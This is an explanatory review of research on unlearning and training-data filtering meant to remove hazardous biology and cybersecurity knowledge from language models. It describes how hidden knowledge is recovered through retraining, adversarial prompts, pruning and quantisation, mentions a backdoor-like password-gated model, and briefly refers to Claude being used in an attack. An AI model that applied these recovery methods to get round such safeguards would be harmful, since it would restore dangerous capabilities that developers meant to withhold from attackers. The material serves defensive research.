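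Suppose a model has unlearned the opening years of 200 bridges, and someone retrains it on the years for 100 of them. Learning that one bridge opened in 1932 doesn't help the model work out when another one did. If it now gives the right years for the other 100 bridges, those years were still in its weights.

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts, three of which models had learned in pretraining. The first was major events and the years they happened. The second was MMLU, a general knowledge test, divided into two groups with no subjects in common. The third was WMDP, without the questions that tested skills or repeated a fact from another question. The fourth was a list of names with random birthdays, which they taught the model themselves.

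For facts learned in pretraining, retraining on the first group restored accuracy on the second to 88% of its level before unlearning. No unlearning method came close to halving accuracy on the second group after retraining, even at settings strong enough to start ruining the model.

The 88% is a share of the original accuracy, apparently with no correction for chance, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scored 75% on four-choice questions, 88% of that is 66%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves 41 of the original 50, or 82%. If the original score was only 50%, the same calculation gives 76%, so most of the knowledge survived in either case.

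One objection is that the test may be too harsh. Even if someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model with perfect precision, the model might still be able to infer the rest from a few facts about Harry Potter and what it still knows. This could happen with a body of connected knowledge, but it is hard to see how a model could infer the year of an unrelated event this way. And if an attacker can restore the knowledge that easily, removing it offers little protection.

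### Facts that did seem to disappear

In Deeb and Roger's first published results, retraining on some of the birthdays brought back the rest, as it had with the other facts. A reviewer's comment then led them to discover that some names mistakenly appeared twice in the data with different birthdays. When they fixed this and repeated the experiment, retraining on some of the birthdays no longer brought back the rest, so unlearning seemed to have removed them from the weights.

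A further experiment makes it unlikely that this result came from an insensitive test. Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays by changing one set of layers, then tried to remove the birthdays by changing only the other layers, which should leave the facts in place. Their test did recover these birthdays.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* suggests in its discussion that these facts may be easier to remove because a random birthday has no connection with anything else, so the model memorises it in isolation. This is plausible, but the year of an event is also fairly isolated, and the years came back about as readily as the WMDP facts. The other suggestion is that fine-tuning stores facts only shallowly, so later training easily erases them. This fits the evidence better, since the birthdays were the only facts the model had learned by fine-tuning. Still,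 the finding that they are easier to remove comes from a single collection of facts.

This is also a reason to be careful with results from TOFU, such as Zhang and colleagues' success with NPO, because models learn about the benchmark's invented authors by fine-tuning too.

### Microsoft's test with invented authors

Unlearning doesn't always remove even facts that models learned by fine-tuning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes a controlled study by researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Models that seemed to have forgotten something revealed it when the researchers changed the questions or prompted the models strategically, without retraining them or changing their weights.

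Microsoft researchers tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, according to 何 (2026) in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*. Four fine-tune the model: NPO, the related SimNPO and AltPO, and RMU, which scrambles the signals inside the model. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, add material to the prompt, and they worked less well when there was a lot to forget.

Using adversarial prompts, the researchers extracted the forgotten facts from the four fine-tuned models in 72.8 to 84.3% of attempts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) leads with the higher figure, but both figures need to be compared with the 87.5% success rate of the same prompts on a model that had not unlearned anything. The best method therefore prevented about a sixth of the leaks, and the worst prevented fewer than one in twenty.

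It would also help to know how often these prompts succeed on a model that was never trained on the invented authors, because some details can be guessed. For example, a model might guess that an author born in Lima writes in Spanish. If correct guesses account for part of the 87.5%, the methods removed a larger share of the real knowledge than the raw figures indicate.

Among the question formats, multiple choice recovered the least from the models, with success rates between 45 and 70%. WMDP consists entirely of multiple-choice questions, so a low score on it could overstate how much a model has forgotten. When the researchers tried seven languages other than English, they recovered facts in only 33 of 1,116 attempts, or about 3%. The authors' biographies are in English, and the original model might have been almost as bad at recalling them in another language, so this result doesn't necessarily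 mean that unlearning works better in other languages.

The Microsoft study is compatible with the corrected birthday result. Deeb and Roger showed that unlearning can remove facts a model learned by fine-tuning, while the Microsoft study shows that common methods often don't. The study also doesn't directly conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models' answers after NPO could pass for those of a retrained model, because they asked ordinary questions and an attacker will try more than that.

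Biographies of invented authors are harmless and much simpler than the ability to carry out a cyberattack, so the leak rates don't directly measure how well unlearning hides dangerous knowledge. But they do show that keeping a model on the developer's own computers does not guarantee that its hidden knowledge stays hidden.

### Looking inside 23 unlearned models

Researchers have to use such indirect tests because nobody can read what a large model knows from its weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies unlearning in networks where this is possible, but those networks have only two layers.

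Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) came closer to doing it for models of a practical size. They did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published it on the company's Alignment Science blog in November. They tested 23 public models that other researchers had already put through unlearning, using the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, a single tested model has about 460,000 neurons, which is common for models with seven or eight billion weights.

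On the standard version of the test, a model chooses the letter A, B, C or D. Many of the 23 models did badly, and some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks what gas yeast gives off when it ferments sugar. A damaged model might choose letters at random, yet still give "carbon dioxide" a probability of 2%, "oxygen" 0.5%, and the other two answers even less. It would fail the standard test but rank the right answer first.

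Shone and Dunlap looked at the questions that each model answered correctly before unlearning. In 14 of the 23 unlearned models, the right answer still ranked first on most of those questions. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

The other nine models may still retain some of the knowledge. Random ranking would put the right answer first about a quarter of the time, so a model that does so 45% of the time has probably kept something. In models treated with two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the right answer ranked first on 32 to 47% of the questions, 新智元 reports. When Shone and Dunlap reversed one part of the change that unlearning had made to the models' internal signals, the figure rose to between 72 and 84%, which shows that the models had kept much of the knowledge they seemed to have lost.

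### Noise that drowns the answer

Shone and Dunlap also tried to find out how knowledge stays hidden in the models. They describe two mechanisms, which are easier to follow if you know roughly what a neuron does.

A neuron in a language model is a small unit that responds more strongly to some kinds of text than to others, and the strength of its response is a single number. Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, which it multiplies by that strength and adds to the signal passing through the network. Later layers use the updated signal.

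Suppose the signal at some point is (3, 1), and a neuron's fixed list is (0.1, −0.2). If the neuron responds with a strength of 1, the signal becomes (3.1, 0.8), a change that barely affects the later layers. If it responds with a strength of 50, the signal becomes (8, −9), and very little of the original is left.

In the first mechanism, unlearning makes certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times as strongly to cybersecurity text as they did before, while their response to other text stays weak, according to Infobae. When the subject comes up, these neurons add so much noise to the signal that the model can no longer work out the answer, even though the knowledge it would have used is still there. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input sets off.

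The methods that do best on the standard test work like a switch that reacts only to the hazardous subject. This makes sense because the test rewards a low score on hazardous questions and an unchanged score on everything else, and such a switch achieves both without deleting any knowledge.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* had earlier found signs of the same thing in RMU. It compared a model before and after RMU and found that its signals on hazardous prompts changed dramatically from the eighth layer onwards. The model's answers turned into strings of disconnected words. RMU is designed to add this noise, so the result is less telling than Shone and Dunlap's finding of the same pattern in the best-scoring methods generally.

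### Answers held back at the last moment

The second mechanism suppresses the answer in the network's last layers. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR work this way, and the model still appears able to calculate the answer in its middle layers.

These methods act through neurons that respond to almost any text. Unlearning makes these neurons respond 3 to 50 times as strongly as before, or hundreds of times with TAR, according to 新智元. The damage therefore spreads well beyond cybersecurity. This fits Zhang and colleagues' 2024 finding that gradient ascent soon reduced a model to gibberish.

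In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen of the altered neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the lost answers ranked first again. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on which neurons were restored, not just on undoing some of the training. If unlearning had erased the facts from across the network, restoring a few dozen of its 460,000 neurons could hardly have brought them back.

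*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion. The researchers located the groups of weights that store hundreds of concepts in two open-weight models, then checked how unlearning affected them. Existing methods barely changed these weights and mostly stopped the model from using them. When the researchers disabled the groups directly, the model lost the concepts, and extracting them with adversarial prompts became harder. At least some knowledge can therefore be removed if someone can find where it is stored. A single concept is a far easier target than a subject such as virology, which includes thousands of facts and the links between them.

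### How much follows from these studies

A model that ranks the right answer first among four may still be unable to explain an attack or carry one out, and Shone and Dunlap did not test whether it could. They also studied public models made for research, so their results may not hold for leading commercial models. As the business magazine Inc. Russia points out, their work does not prove that complete removal is impossible, since it covers particular methods applied to particular models.

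Shone and Dunlap are nevertheless pessimistic about unlearning after training. They suspect that a trained model may be unable to fully forget cybersecurity knowledge that was not in the forget set. They also think that erasing knowledge might produce worse results on today's tests than hiding it, because hazardous facts are closely connected to useful ones and removing them would cause visible damage. If they are right, the usual way of choosing a method favours those that hide knowledge with the least damage. They suggest isolating dangerous knowledge during training instead.

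Goel et al. (2026) propose a way to measure how much knowledge a model keeps after unlearning. They compare the model's internal signals before and after unlearning and treat the information that both versions share as residual knowledge. Models with more residual knowledge tend to be more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct forgotten material. They turn this measure into a risk score for deciding when a system should decline to answer. That could help when a developer hosts the model, but anyone who ran their own copy could leave the score out.

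### Knowledge that returns by accident

Forgotten knowledge can also come back by accident. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that simple fine-tuning can inadvertently reintroduce concepts a model had supposedly lost. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records might undo part of the unlearning without ever finding out.

Researchers reported in October 2024 that 4-bit compression can also undo unlearning. Large models need a lot of memory, so people often compress them to run on cheaper computers. One common method stores each weight less precisely. With 4 bits per weight, only 16 values are possible, and each weight is rounded to the nearest one.

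Rounding could do this by erasing the changes that unlearning made to the weights. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Compression rounds both values to 0.3, so the change is lost. Unlearning methods try to change the model as little as possible to preserve its useful abilities, and small changes are the kind that rounding removes.

Pruning also compresses a model, by setting its least important weights to zero. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, an informal experiment published on a forum, applied pruning to models that had unlearned a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. With enough pruning, nearly all the suppressed knowledge came back after each of the three unlearning methods tested.

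One of these methods, GradDiff, combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. It badly damaged the model, which scored 0.465 for general usefulness, compared with 0.648 for a model never trained on the forgotten authors. After light pruning, usefulness rose to 0.637, and the score for the forgotten facts reached 0.979 out of 1. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* points out that a developer who checked only usefulness would think pruning had repaired the model and would see no sign that the forgotten facts were back.

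This is a small experiment on facts the model learned by fine-tuning, so the results may not hold for hazardous knowledge in a large model. A developer who plans to release compressed versions of an unlearned model can easily check by running the same tests on those versions as on the original.

### Why claims of lasting removal need hard tests

Several research groups have tried to develop unlearning that survives further training. Their claims are hard to judge because an attacker can vary the training data, the number of steps, the size of each step and other settings. A method may withstand one combination and fail immediately against another.

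Deeb and Roger could not reproduce the results of one method that was supposed to be fairly robust to fine-tuning. It closely resembled another method that fails if the attacker chooses better training settings. In the broadest result of this kind, from February 2026, researchers searched thoroughly through the possible settings and found that none of the unlearning methods they tested withstood relearning.

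A failed attempt at relearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, just as a model failing a test is weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. The people who develop an unlearning method are also the least likely to search hard for relearning settings that defeat it.

A test that relies on fine-tuning is less informative when the unlearning method was built to resist fine-tuning, because that resistance could also hide remaining knowledge from the test. The discussion of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* includes the example of a model that recalls hazardous facts only when a prompt contains a secret password. If that model also resisted fine-tuning, Deeb and Roger's test would wrongly suggest that the facts were gone. Nobody has reported such a model after ordinary unlearning.

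### Changing fewer weights, or the right ones

Two of the proposed repairs are based on the idea that ordinary unlearning changes too much that is unrelated to the dangerous knowledge. These unrelated changes damage the model, and further training quickly reverses them.

At each step, MUDMAN, published in 2025, changes only the weights that unlearning and training on harmless text would move in the same direction. It also controls the size of the unlearning steps and trains against a copy of the model that is being trained to relearn the material. Its developers reported that it did 40% better than TAR at preventing dangerous abilities from coming back. TAR is a fairly weak baseline, given that Shone and Dunlap place it among the methods that merely suppress answers.

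*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) describes a method that aims to target only what is specific to the dangerous content. When a model processes a sentence about a dangerous virus, most of its internal activity relates to other things, such as English grammar, the style of a scientific paper and biology in general. An ordinary unlearning step disturbs all of this. CIR uses a statistical technique to find the patterns that many texts share and removes them from the calculation before working out how to change the weights.

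As a simplified example, suppose a model represents a sentence as (9, 1), where the first number reflects features common to nearly all text and the second reflects the dangerous fact. An ordinary unlearning step would act mostly on the first number because it is much larger. CIR sets the first number to zero when calculating the step, which leaves (0, 1), so the step acts only on the second.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, using facts from WMDP, then attacked the model to try to bring the facts back. After the attack, the model's accuracy on the biology facts was still lower than before unlearning, and the drop was 80 times as large as with the best older method they tried. For cybersecurity, the drop was 30 times as large. The model's prediction error on ordinary encyclopaedia text rose by only 0.1%.

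These ratios may overstate the improvement. If the older method's accuracy had recovered to within 0.2 percentage points of its original level, a drop 80 times as large would be 16 points. That would be a real improvement, but a model that started at 65% would still score 49%, far above guessing. The small rise in prediction error is a clearer success. The developers also tested the method against their own attacks, on a model with eight billion weights, which is small compared with leading models.

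Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don’t Forget Your Embeddings*, think that other unlearning methods miss some of the knowledge. Most methods change the network's middle layers, but the model's embeddings also contain some knowledge. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model begins to process a word or piece of a word. The embedding for a toxin's name, for instance, might contain information about what the toxin does. Their method, EMBER, edits the embeddings and works alongside other unlearning methods. They report that it makes erasure more complete and more resistant to relearning.

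Teaching a model false facts is a more drastic idea. If a model has read many convincing documents with wrong answers about a dangerous subject, it may no longer be able to tell which answers are right, and retraining it on a few true facts shouldn't help it identify the others. Deeb and Roger tried a simple version, which did not work, but they think a more careful one might. The obvious drawback is that users with good reasons for asking would also get wrong answers, and some would believe them.

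### Training a partly randomised copy

UNDO goes further than the other repairs because it replaces much of what is in the weights. An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* shows why UNDO's developers thought this was necessary.

Researchers trained one model on both harmless and unwanted data, and another on the harmless data alone. The second model was what perfect unlearning should produce. They then trained the first model to copy the second model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. Judged only by its answers, the first model would have seemed to have forgotten the unwanted skill. Yet when the researchers trained both models on that skill, the first learned it much faster, because its weights still held the skill.

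They also trained a third model to copy the same outputs, but started it from random weights. It relearned the skill much more slowly than the first model. So copying the behaviour of a model without the skill is enough to prevent fast relearning, provided the copy starts from weights that don't already contain the skill.

UNDO applies this in three steps:

1. Make the model unlearn the skill with an ordinary method, even one that only hides it.
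2. Make a copy and partly randomise its weights, which damages its hidden knowledge along with everything else.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the outputs of the unlearned model.

The third step, distillation, restores the useful abilities, because the unlearned model still shows them. It should not restore the unwanted skill, which the unlearned model never displays. Some hidden knowledge survives if the copy is only slightly randomised, but heavy randomisation means it has to relearn almost everything.

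On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, models treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, and UNDO used 60 to 80% as much computing power as retraining. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with older unlearning methods, because a model that never saw the data is the proper standard. But the comparison was possible only with models small enough to train from scratch several times, and the tasks were far simpler than biology. UNDO also made unlearning harder to reverse on the more realistic WMDP benchmark.

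The amount of computing UNDO needs would be a serious obstacle to using it on a leading model. If pretraining took 100 days, UNDO would take 60 to 80 days on the same computers. According to *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a later reflection on the project, unlearning is attractive mainly because it promises to produce, with much less computing, a model like one that never saw the data. UNDO seems to come closer to such a model than other methods do, but it gives up most of the saving in computing.

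Some readers of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* questioned whether UNDO is different from data filtering, in which a developer removes hazardous documents before training. If a model produces noise on anything that looks harmful and behaves normally otherwise, a copy trained on its outputs has in effect learned from filtered data. UNDO differs somewhat in practice because a developer can start from an existing model and doesn't have to sort through all the original training data. But according to the published figures, filtering the data and retraining from scratch would take only 25 to 67% more computing power than UNDO.

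## Can dangerous knowledge be kept separate from the start of training?

Because removing knowledge from a trained model is hard, a developer may do better to control what the model learns during training. Data filtering removes hazardous documents before training begins. Gradient routing, a newer approach, trains the model on those documents but confines most of what it learns from them to weights that the developer can later delete.

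In tests on fairly small models, both approaches withstood retraining much better than ordinary unlearning. But anyone with the right data can still retrain a filtered model with little compute, and neither approach helps with a danger nobody foresaw before training.

### How a data filter works

A training collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, and checking every one with a capable AI model would cost too much. Filters therefore often begin with a cheap check and look closely only at the documents it flags. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used two stages to find hazardous biology:

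1. A program searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained too few of these words to need a closer look, so they stayed in the training data.
2. A small classifier read the rest and gave each document a score. The researchers dropped every document that scored above a threshold.

The classifier needed less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

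O'Brien and colleagues preferred to discard too much text rather than too little. Their strongest filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main collection. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that such a filter caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Several large developers say they filter their training data too, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had published exactly what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

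### Models that never read the material

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on the full collection and some on filtered versions. They tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, but found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore also tested the models without showing them the choices, by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the answers separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

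The 46% is also a reason to be suspicious of unlearned models that score close to 25% on WMDP. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology could still gain points from clues such as answer length. A score that low may mean unlearning has stopped the model from handling such questions normally.

To test whether the filtered models could be taught the missing knowledge, the researchers retrained them on about 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from WMDP's biology forget set. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, whereas defences added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, filtering can be more than ten times as effective against such retraining as those defences. UK AISI helped to run the study, so its assessment is not independent.

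The researchers also retrained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. This did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after training to scramble a model's internal signals on harmful text. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records is therefore unlikely to bring back dangerous knowledge by accident.

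Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the researchers gave the filtered models a summary of a scientific paper and a question about it, the models answered well. An AI agent with web access could find such papers itself, much as Claude read the manufacturer's documentation in the Monterrey attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. That is true of a single fact, but less so of a task that requires finding and combining many documents.

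Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them do badly even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and put the information in the prompt.

They also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats, hoping to make it harder for an attacker to teach the model the truth. This did not clearly help, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

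### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%.

Guessing would give 25%, so the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8 points above it. The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report is the fall in this margin. The score itself fell by only 2.9 percentage points, and the filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, coding or prose.

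The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would reduce a more capable model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues also chose a threshold that did no measurable harm to useful abilities, which may be why their filter had a fairly small effect. They did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

A classifier that does well in testing may still filter real training data poorly. The researchers' most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection. They used a much smaller classifier instead and tried adding Claude as a second check. The resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering. Claude had done well on documents written by AI models, and the researchers suspect that real training documents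 were too different.

These filters keep or discard whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, so a model could still learn from the rest of an article that contained a dangerous passage. This gave a better balance between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest. They still call filtering a blunt instrument, because their classifier identifies text about a subject, which is not quite the same as text that teaches a dangerous skill.

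### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Developers of open-weight biological design models already rely heavily on filtering training data. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere tested how well this kind of safeguard works.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. The researchers trained some models on all the available proteins and others on collections without viral proteins.

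The filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Its effect grew with model size. Larger unfiltered models were much better than small ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but filtered models improved only 36% as much with size. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much as unfiltered models.

Most of the effect came from the one family of viruses that the unfiltered models had learned best. Filtering may therefore make little difference for viruses that a model would have learned poorly anyway.

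The researchers then retrained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. This restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective, but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the relevant data. An earlier study, Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that retraining can sometimes restore filtered knowledge quickly.

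Predicting viral proteins is only a stand-in for dangerous ability. Maiwald and colleagues did not test whether any of the models could help someone cause harm.

### Why the findings on durability differ

O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as resistant to tampering, while Maiwald and colleagues say it is not durable. Much of this disagreement comes from their using different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with defences added after training, and it does far better. Maiwald and colleagues consider how much an attacker would have to spend, and estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100.

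The two attacks also used similar amounts of computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 13 billion billion operations. The largest protein model needed 14 to 24 billion billion operations to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens of retraining is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect getting good data to be the greater obstacle. Even WMDP was expensive to create, and truly dangerous text might take more expertise to collect. But most viral protein sequences are in public databases. Filtering therefore probably protects a chatbot better than a protein model, mainly because the text needed to retrain the chatbot is scarce.

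Retraining an unlearned model mostly uncovers knowledge it still has, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the material for the first time. Filtering cannot prevent the model from learning that material later.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try to slow that learning. They filtered medical text out of the training data and also used gradient ascent during training to make the model worse at predicting such text. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, a model with a billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining text as one that had only been filtered.

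This is a large improvement, though it was shown for one subject and in fairly small models. If it raised the cost of an attack from $100 to $2,000, a criminal group could still easily afford it. But Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models cost more to restore, and they think the cost could become a real obstacle for models much larger than theirs.

### Sending dangerous knowledge to chosen weights

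A filtered model is of little use to a vaccine laboratory that needs the missing knowledge. Filters also miss some hazardous documents, and the model learns from those. Gradient routing is meant to solve both problems.

In the toy model with two weights, both answers depended on both weights. Gradient routing is meant to prevent this overlap during training. The basic method, described in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), multiplies each change that training would make to a weight by a number, usually 0 or 1, that depends on what the text is about.

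Suppose a model has three weights and its developer reserves the third for virology. Training on a virology paper would normally change the weights by (0.2, −0.1, 0.3). Multiplying these numbers by (0, 0, 1) gives (0, 0, 0.3), so only the third weight changes. After training, the developer can set that weight to zero and leave the others alone.

#### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of every layer and treats the training text in three ways:

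- Text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless trains the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learns to work without them.
- Text without a clear label trains the whole model in the usual way.

SGTM is meant to work even when the labels miss some of the hazardous text. To test this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They left about 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, unlabelled. With data filtering, the model would have learned from all of that unlabelled text. With SGTM, the model knew only as much Spanish after they deleted the reserved weights as an ordinary model would learn from about a million tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model.

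This probably works because the labelled text soon makes the reserved weights good at Spanish, so most of the learning from unlabelled Spanish text then happens in those weights too. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the size of the changes to the weights. The leak was also smaller in larger models, although even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

In a second test, they removed biology from a 254-million-weight model they had trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained it on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as a model that had learned the subject normally.

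| Method | Retraining steps needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Filter that removed biology articles | 325 |
| Filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

SGTM lasted seven times as long as RMU but no longer than the strict filter. It preserved more of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry than that filter did. However, training took about 5 or 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

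The models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. They expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable to an attacker who puts the missing information in the prompt.

### GRAM: one model with several switches

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Most of them work at the research company AE Studio, and they developed the method with Anthropic. It is called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, and has four steps:

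1. Before training, the developer chooses categories of dual-use knowledge, such as virology and cybersecurity. Each category gets its own module, a small group of extra neurons in every layer.
2. When the model trains on general text, its general weights learn as usual. The software sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
3. When the model trains on virology text, it uses the general weights and the virology module together to predict the next word. The module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn only some of the time. The other modules stay off.
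4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, or switch it on only for approved users.

The developer has to decide how often to update the general weights in the third step. Updating them more often makes the model better at virology but leaves more of the knowledge outside the module. In the main test with real data, the general weights had a 50% chance of being updated on each batch of dual-use text, so the separation was only partial.

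#### Why four modules give 16 configurations

Each layer adds together the outputs of its general part and of whichever modules are on:

output = general(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + *m*₃ × module₃(*x*) + *m*₄ × module₄(*x*)

Here *x* is the signal entering that part of the layer, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if off. Each module can be switched on or off independently, so four modules give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations from a single training run. A developer using data filtering would have to train 16 models to get the same 16.

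The main experiments cover six of these configurations: all modules off, each module on by itself, and all four on. With all four on, the model did as well on virology as it did with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with more than one module on at a time. This makes it plausible that the other ten configurations would also work.

#### What the tests found

In the test with real data, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights. The four categories were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a category's module worked about as well as never training on that category, and general performance stayed close to normal.

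GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary model at different points in its training. A score of 0.5 means the model did as well as the ordinary one halfway through training, and 1 means it did as well as the finished one. With labels on only half the data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed categories and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. A score of 0.60 doesn't necessarily mean that the model kept the dangerous knowledge, because a model can predict much of a virology paper just by knowing English and how scientists write.

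Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and on the removed categories it fell further behind ordinary models of the same size as the models got larger. The researchers caution that larger models were still better at those categories in absolute terms than smaller ones. They trained only one GRAM model at each of the two largest sizes, and the largest gave an odd result for virology with the module on, which they attribute to its training settings.

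When the researchers retrained the models on a small sample of the removed material, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. An unlearning method they tested for comparison lost most of its effect. But the sample contained only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many. Nobody yet knows how well GRAM would resist that much retraining.

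A simpler method trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small, removable set of weights for each category. It did nearly as well as GRAM in the main test, but less well when several sets were active at once or when labels were missing. A developer with good labels might still prefer it because it changes the original training less.

#### What GRAM could be used for

GRAM would fit well with tiered access. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Before releasing an open-weight version, the developer would have to delete the dangerous modules, because anyone with the complete weights could switch them back on.

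This approach is still experimental. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any of its production Claude models and may never do so. The tests measured how well models predict the next word, so they don't show what a model with a deleted module could still do on a real task. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge to be confined to a module.

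### Choosing the categories before training

All of these methods require the developer to choose the categories before training begins. Someone must decide which documents a filter should discard, and GRAM needs a module and some labelled text for each category. GRAM can still work when half the labels are missing, but it can't reliably isolate a subject that nobody thought to label.

Suppose a developer trains a model with a virology module and learns after release that the model is dangerously good at designing toxins. Switching off the virology module might barely affect that skill. The developer could train a new model with a module for toxins, but this would mean repeating the most expensive stage of development while the old model was still in use or offline. Most of today's models have no such modules, so their developers can't use this method even against dangers they already know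 about.

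## Can a dangerous skill be removed without damaging useful ones?

A developer can probably remove a rare fact from a model while barely damaging its other abilities. Removing a whole subject also makes the model less useful to people who work in neighbouring fields. A general skill, such as finding flaws in software, may be impossible to remove without making the model worse at ordinary work. The main obstacle is entanglement, which means that harmful and harmless knowledge depend on some of the same parts of the model.

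### A fact, a subject and a skill

A model might have learned the factory password for a particular industrial controller. Few documents mention that password and nothing else the model learned depends on it, so removing it would hardly affect other answers.

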